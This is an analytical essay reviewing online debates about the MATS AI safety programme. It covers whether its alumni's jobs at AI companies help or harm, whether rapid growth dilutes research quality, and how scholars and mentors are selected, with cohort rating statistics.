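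If Habryka is right about the labs and safety work at every for-profit company is worthless, 58 out of 100 alumni are doing useful safety work. With 10 in capabilities and *r* = 5, the net benefit is 58 − 2 = 56. Each of the 22 at companies would have to do about 2.5 times as much harm as another safety researcher does good to bring the total to zero. That much harm is unlikely if their main effect is to give their employers some extra legitimacy, but less unlikely if their work makes models easier to sell. Habryka would also probably not accept that the other 58 are all useful.

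In another commenter's account of the sceptic's case, safety organisations have no customers to tell them whether they are succeeding, so they follow funders, the labs and what people in the San Francisco Bay Area admire, all of which favour work that the labs want. On this view, MATS spends scarce charitable money recruiting and training staff for some of the richest companies in the world. Kidd answered that MATS picks some mentors for diversity, puts people who disagree with one another on its selection committee, and makes them declare conflicts of interest. These measures may widen the range of research at MATS, but they do not change which employers can afford to hire its alumni.

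Habryka also expected many new "safety" founders to end up selling reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks on which models train by trial and error, to the labs. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. Habryka replied that the business had only just become profitable and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two. A third participant thought that environments built with safety in mind would do more good than harm, because deliberate deception is easier to spot in a model that lies less in ordinary use.

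### Recruits who join or found a lab

The most vivid example in the thread comes from someone who helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. This recruiter's clearest effect was on a participant who at first seemed uninterested in AI safety but by the end had decided to work on it. A few months later the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still doing so in 2025. The recruiter called this "paradoxical impact" and thought it disturbingly common. A recruiter can redirect someone's career after a few conversations, but knows little about that person's goals and has almost no control over what they do next.

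MATS has some protection against this. It works with people for months rather than days, and most of them already know machine learning, so it is less likely to bring a complete outsider into the industry. Kidd still found the story worrying. He noted that people in AI safety did not yet shun OpenAI when those workshops took place, and that the companies MATS alumni join today could lose the field's trust in the same way. He accepted that some people would end up doing counterproductive work, because he thought the field had to grow to solve alignment in time. The recruiter, who knew little about MATS, guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm, but would be "very alarmed" by the 27% figure in Kidd's place. Kidd had mistakenly given this as the share of alumni at frontier labs, and later corrected it to the share of safety alumni at for-profit companies.

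People who found AI labs can do far more damage than people who work at them. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all, loosely speaking, grew out of efforts to build a community around existential risk, and that if those companies count, field-building has probably done much more harm than good. Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who blames field-building for the labs must also credit it with the benefits, including a long public record of taking the danger seriously and a community that people now turn to for advice.

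Bergal gave similar reasons and was more optimistic. Bergal doubted that AI would have developed much more slowly without field-building, and thought people would have faced the risks more blindly and with less time to prepare usefully. Bergal also argued that AI now attracts so much money and interest that a training programme can add little to its speed. As a funder of MATS, Bergal has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about money and interest is persuasive for ordinary alumni, because one more engineer makes far less difference to a huge industry than to the small one of 2015. It is weaker for alumni who found companies, since a new company can change how its rivals behave.

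Habryka suggested judging field-building projects roughly by whether they mostly send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or to places that reward them for helping others understand what is going on. MATS does some of both. Kidd thinks most safety start-ups would find it hard to do serious harm, but he made an exception for a new frontier AI company. None of the alumni start-ups that MATS named when recruiting for summer 2026 is a frontier AI company. But about a tenth of alumni have founded something, and a single frontier company among them could outweigh a great many safety jobs.

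## Whether growth lowers the quality and independence of research

Kidd's 2023 post opens by warning about newcomers who are either naive or too deferential, but every safeguard it lists on this point targets deference. Naive newcomers have not learned what experienced researchers know, while deferential ones have accepted it without checking the assumptions. A programme that teaches people to rely on their mentors can therefore make them less naive but more deferential.

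### Learning from mentors without deferring to them

MATS told scholars to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn a mentor's view of the problem well enough to reason with it, but not accept its conclusions on the mentor's authority. It encouraged scholars to treat their projects as their own, and several changed mentors during the programme when their interests diverged. Scholars usually shared an office with others in their stream, so MATS mixed the streams in housing and discussion groups. It also invited seminar speakers who disagreed with one another.

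The most concrete safeguard was a research plan, due one month into the in-person phase. Each scholar had to describe a threat model (how AI could cause a catastrophe), a theory of change (how the research would make that less likely) and a plan of action with outputs and deadlines. Scholars who have merely picked up a mentor's project should struggle with the first two parts, where they have to explain why the project is worth doing. But they can copy the mentor's reasons too, and it is hard to tell from a plan whether its writer has tested those reasons.

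For summer 2023, MATS reported a modest 5.9 out of 10 for scholars' theories of change, where 10 meant "substantially developed". MATS (2026) later analysed its selection records and found that grades for research plans correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings of the same people, and that the correlation weakened with each cohort. The graders may have noticed something that mentors missed, or the quality of a plan may be a poor predictor of the quality of the research.

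Scholars could also turn to the Scholar Support staff, who had no part in evaluating them. In summer 2023, 49 of 60 scholars met these staff at least once, for an average of 3.4 hours in total. Scholars valued the help at $3,705 on average, but the median was $750, so a few evidently gained far more than the rest. Every fellow now has a research manager. According to someone who has done the job in London, fellows meet their mentor for half an hour a week by default, and the manager helps with nearly everything else. The manager also tells MATS how engaged each fellow is, so support is less separate from evaluation than intended, and a fellow hoping for an extension might be less frank.

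A LessWrong commenter noticed that the post's worries about dilution and deference conflict. Dilution happens partly because inexperienced people learn from one another instead of from experienced researchers, which makes it a problem of too little deference. The commenter thought newcomers should start by deferring, since a field that is making any progress must contain people worth learning from. The commenter also thought more mentors should be willing to teach and fewer should worry that deference is bad.

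Kidd replied that MATS tries to prevent two failures in turn. The first is a field full of overconfident novices who repeat basic mistakes because nobody has absorbed what the experts know. To prevent this, MATS selects people who can learn from a mentor, and has generally refused to take anyone without one. The second is a field stuck in its existing approaches because everybody defers to the experts, so MATS also makes scholars examine their assumptions and argue with their peers.

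This reply identifies mentors as the safeguard against naivety, which the post had not done. The remedy for deference is less secure because it depends on how much the other scholars understand. MATS had counted it as a strength that scholars spent far more time with their peers than with their mentors, but the commenter blamed this for dilution.

### The dilution argument in 2025

By November 2025 Kidd was much less worried that growth would dilute the field. In 2023 he had called the concern real and important, but in *AI safety undervalues founders* he wrote, "I confess that I don't really understand this concern." He argued that if beginners' courses attracted many weak candidates, grantmakers and selective programmes such as MATS could still enforce high standards. Forums could moderate more strictly or change how votes affect a post's visibility, and funders could slow the field's growth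 as a last resort. He doubted that average quality had to fall, since most smart people work outside AI safety, and he expected a bigger field to achieve more even if average quality fell.

The claim about a bigger field holds if newcomers don't reduce existing researchers' output. Suppose 100 researchers produce one unit of useful work each, and 100 newcomers produce 0.2 units each. Average output falls from 1 to 0.6, but the total rises from 100 to 120. But if the original researchers lose more than a fifth of their output to reading applications and correcting mistakes, the field produces less than before. Most of the objections Kidd received are about ways this could happen.

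One commenter pointed out that filtering takes money and the time of highly skilled people. Having many applications also forces selectors to filter more aggressively, so they overlook more good candidates. Strict selection at MATS would not help local groups, where people need able peers in order to develop before they apply. The commenter also suspected that a few researchers do most of the valuable work, and that a high density of talent attracts them more than a large field does.

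The same commenter compared rapid growth to "Eternal September". Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, used to get a wave of new students every September, and the regulars taught them the customs. Once commercial providers began bringing in newcomers all year round, the regulars could no longer keep up. Similarly, a field that grows too fast has too few experienced people to pass on its knowledge.

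The seriousness of this problem depends on how fast the field grows. If nobody leaves, a field that grows by a fraction *g* each year has a share *g*/(1 + *g*) of people in their first year. At the 25% annual growth Kidd reported, that is one person in five. He wanted the field to grow between 10-fold and 100-fold in eight years. Tenfold growth would mean about 33% a year and one newcomer in every four people, which is close to today's share. Hundredfold growth would mean about 78% a year and 44% newcomers, which would make the comparison with Usenet much more worrying. Newcomers would also be concentrated in courses and local groups, where experienced people are already scarce.

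Habryka objected that filtering people out creates enemies. He argued that people who have built an identity around AI safety, and feel that they deserve its resources, will respond to rejection by learning to look like good candidates, which makes every way of judging talent less reliable. In the worst case, they will organise to lower the field's standards so that they can get in. He thought elite universities had come under similar pressure to relax admissions and inflate grades.

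Kidd answered that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower it. He acknowledged that the pressure might come later or affect the field as a whole, and that Habryka had more experience of judging grants. He considered what had happened at universities undesirable but not fatal. Another field-builder in the thread noted that investment banks and trading firms also attract crowds of applicants who study the selection criteria, and seem to cope. The field-builder acknowledged that AI safety has much weaker feedback than these firms, which soon find out whether an employee makes money. A bad choice in AI safety can therefore go unnoticed for years.

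There is some sign of the gaming Habryka described. About 394 applicants for summer 2026 took a test of research judgement, and MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* lists "Cheated" among the possible results, for people caught misusing AI tools. This kind of cheating is common wherever tests matter, and it is not the organised pressure Habryka feared. The test of motives has a subtler problem. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matches a reference ordering. Applicants can score well by working out what MATS believes, while someone who has thought hard about the question and disagrees will lose points. The test is meant to screen out naive or badly motivated people, but it may favour deferential ones.

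### Whether the scholars have got better or worse

In the discussion under his 2025 post, Kidd said that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who finished the application. The acceptance rate for mentors had fallen from 100% to 27%. He added that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, had consistently risen. Habryka thought the median participant had obviously got worse over the last few cohorts. He said that half the participants could not really explain at the end of the programme why AI might be an existential risk, and that their eyes glazed over when he brought up strategy. Kidd said that, in his experience, the claim about half the participants was wrong.

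A falling acceptance rate can accompany either a better or a worse intake. If 90 people apply for 30 places and 30 of them are suitable, the acceptance rate is 33%. A selection process that passes every suitable applicant and 5% of the others would pass 3 unsuitable people, about one in eleven of those who pass. If 700 people apply for the same 30 places and still only 30 are suitable, the rate falls to 4.3%, but the same process passes about 33 unsuitable people, more than half of those who pass. The intake would then be worse, whereas it would be better if most of the extra applicants were suitable. Habryka made the related point that his argument already assumes a falling rate, because more applicants means more people trying to game the process. Kidd replied that he had not meant the figures as a rebuttal on their own. For summer 2026, MATS had 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers,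 so the rate rose slightly to 5.5%, but this doesn't show whether the intake got better or worse either.

Mentors' ratings are better evidence, but they don't show the steady rise that Kidd described. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings out of 10 for four cohorts:

| Cohort | People rated | Average rating | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (summer 2024) | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
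| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

When Kidd wrote, cohort 8 was the latest to have finished, and its average rating was the lowest of the three then available, though he may have been thinking of a longer period. Ratings rose in cohort 9, but MATS describes the whole series as remarkably stable. The figures don't show the continuous decline Habryka describes either, but they can't rule it out, because mentors may judge people against others they have recently taught. Mentors also mark differently. Commenting on an earlier MATS report, one mentor wrote that they gave 7s and 8s to people who seemed exciting and felt bad about giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified.

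Habryka suspected that any rise came from MATS recruiting more mentors who wanted machine learning skill and then finding scholars who had it. Kidd called this "basically correct". Ratings broken down by mentor would help separate the two effects, but neither man had them. After interviewing employers in late 2025, MATS recommended standardised mentor evaluations.

Mentors' ratings do not clearly separate technical ability from understanding of AI risk. Mentors score scholars on skill in the research area, execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission. The four scores are correlated, and a single factor accounts for 60–70% of their variation. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which mentors impressed by one quality also give higher scores for the others. A scholar who runs excellent experiments may therefore get a high score for safety knowledge that the mentor has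 not examined closely.

The coding scores are even less informative about research. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the test with admissions and with mentors' ratings in cohorts 7 to 9. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time. Among those admitted, though, the rank correlation between coding scores and mentors' overall ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in the three cohorts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Rising scores show that MATS was admitting better coders, but not that they were better researchers. MATS recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

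In cohort 8, people with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks for safety knowledge and for commitment, with a correlation of −0.33 in each case. Selection alone can produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that good coders in general care less about AI risk. An applicant who codes badly gets in only by being strong in some other way, perhaps in commitment, so the two qualities can be negatively correlated among those admitted even if they are unrelated among applicants. The samples were also small (57 to 71 people), and the pattern had largely faded by cohort 9.

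These records also bear on Kidd's confidence in strict selection. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that everything MATS measured at the application stage explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS concluded that it could hope to identify people who were unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the best applicants was largely guesswork. Since rejected applicants never receive ratings, the figures probably understate how well selection works across the whole pool. Such a process can keep out most weak candidates, as Kidd's defence requires, but it will be much worse at finding the exceptional few, who matter most if a handful of researchers produce most of the value.

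Someone who attended both cohort 4, in 2023, and cohort 8 guessed that quality had slipped slightly, though cohort 8 had some excellent people. Especially impressive people were rarer in cohort 8, but so were very incompetent ones. Some members of cohort 8 seemed never to have thought about existential risk. Most were very concerned about it, though when asked, the participant put that majority closer to 55% than 80%. This doesn't confirm Habryka's claim about half the cohort, because the less concerned members may still have understood the argument. Participants had to take an online course on the fundamentals of AI safety before cohort 4, but not before cohort 8.

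A commenter suggested that early scholars, chosen for their interest in a niche subject, might have been worse on average but more varied than later ones, and so have included more outstanding people. Kidd could then be right that later scholars are better on average, and Habryka right that the early cohorts contributed more. The commenter called this about 80% armchair reasoning, but it fits the participant's account well.

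### Selecting for skill or for concern about risk

Much of this dispute is about what makes a good scholar. Kidd pointed to technical ability, while Habryka said he didn't "care much for ML skill at the margin" and wanted people who understood the danger and could judge which research mattered. Kidd accepted that the typical scholar spent far more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than three years earlier, but he thought this was good. MATS had repeatedly tried workshops and reading groups on strategy, but they drew little interest compared with its seminars.

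In 2023, Kidd refused to relax selection for people motivated by catastrophic risk. By 2025, more and more mentors were choosing mainly for the ability to carry out research, with little regard for knowledge of AI safety strategy, and Kidd called this "a feature, not a bug". The two positions are compatible, strictly speaking, because someone can be strongly motivated to reduce the risk and know little about the strategic debates, and MATS still tests applicants' motives. But when mentors make the final choice and care mostly about research ability, motivation counts for less than Kidd once insisted it should.

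Supporters of the change argue that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out. Alignment experiments now need complicated training systems and people to run them, and a good engineer can build useful research tools without believing that AI threatens humanity. One critic replied that such a person would usually find a better-paid or more interesting job making AI more powerful. MATS has no control over people once they leave, so the critic thought the best way for it to influence what they do next was to select motivated people and cultivate their motivation. This argument is persuasive for an early-career programme. A mentor who needs an experiment finished this summer has good reason to choose the best engineer, but MATS has to consider that engineer's next twenty years of work. One participant in the discussion came to support a compromise in which mentors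 keep a large say and MATS corrects for their short-term interests.

A MATS mentor in the thread rejected both standards. The mentor doubted that programmes should select technical researchers for concern about existential risk, and wanted people with a deep desire to understand how intelligence works. Most projects at a recent MATS poster session seemed shallow to the mentor, who said that three months is a short time for deep work and that scholars' careers benefit most from projects others can easily assess, even when their mentors would prefer them to think. For the latest cohort, the mentor had deliberately picked people who would be happy to sit and think without producing much. If the mentor is right about these incentives, telling scholars to own their projects will not by itself make their research independent.

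### Who chooses the mentors

Because mentors decide so much, the range of ideas at MATS depends heavily on which mentors it accepts. In its account of the winter 2024–25 round, MATS describes a "chain of trust" in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose scholars, and scholars often choose their projects, with MATS staff overseeing each step. This is meant to produce sensible choices even where the staff are not experts. Habryka considered the staff's lack of research experience the programme's biggest problem because it made MATS harder to steer.

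That winter, 87 people applied to be mentors. They asked for a total of 223 scholars, but MATS expected to have 80. MATS listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and recruited 12. The advisers rated the mentor applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in their own areas, and the median applicant received four reviews. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly to offset the advisers' biases. Kidd later cited these "diversity picks" against the charge of groupthink.

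MATS has used mentor selection to correct an imbalance before. One critic recalled that between a third and a half of the projects in cohort 5, in winter 2023–24, were on mechanistic interpretability. After that cohort, MATS decided to introduce the advisory board and reduce interpretability's dominance. A year later it accepted 7 of 24 interpretability applicants, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control. The critic thought better of MATS as a result. Although MATS was widening its range of topics, its list of changes also included screening more applicants for software engineering skill, which narrowed the kind of person it looked for.

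A weakness of this arrangement is that scholars can argue freely with their mentors and still never work alongside someone whose approach the advisers rated below 5. Only one of the 12 advisers worked on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals and agency are. Another commenter counted six mentors in roughly that area in an early cohort, but only two in a recent, much larger one. MATS at first kept the advisers anonymous so they could be candid. A LessWrong reader objected that outsiders could not judge the process from statistics about the advisers' fields alone, and MATS later named ten of the 12, including Neel Nanda and the MATS alumnus Marius Hobbhahn. MATS ignored any ratings that advisers gave themselves.

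A commenter called Jeremy complained under Kidd's 2025 post that MATS had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment and replaced them with people working on easy, useless ones. Kidd answered that this referred to two mentors, one of whom seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research scholar. He thought both did important research. He said the decision had been tough and was based on the committee's advice and feedback from past scholars, and that he had offered to help both mentors hire. Jeremy confirmed that he had meant those two and said he knew no details. He added a note to his comment calling it a "very low effort criticism without argument".

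He later praised MATS as the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered and said it supported good research overall. He explained that most of his disagreements were with the alignment field as a whole. But he still held Kidd responsible for setting better priorities than the field does, and he did not accept deferring to a committee as an excuse. He did accept a defence of the research choices themselves, which he said Kidd and his colleagues were happy to give.
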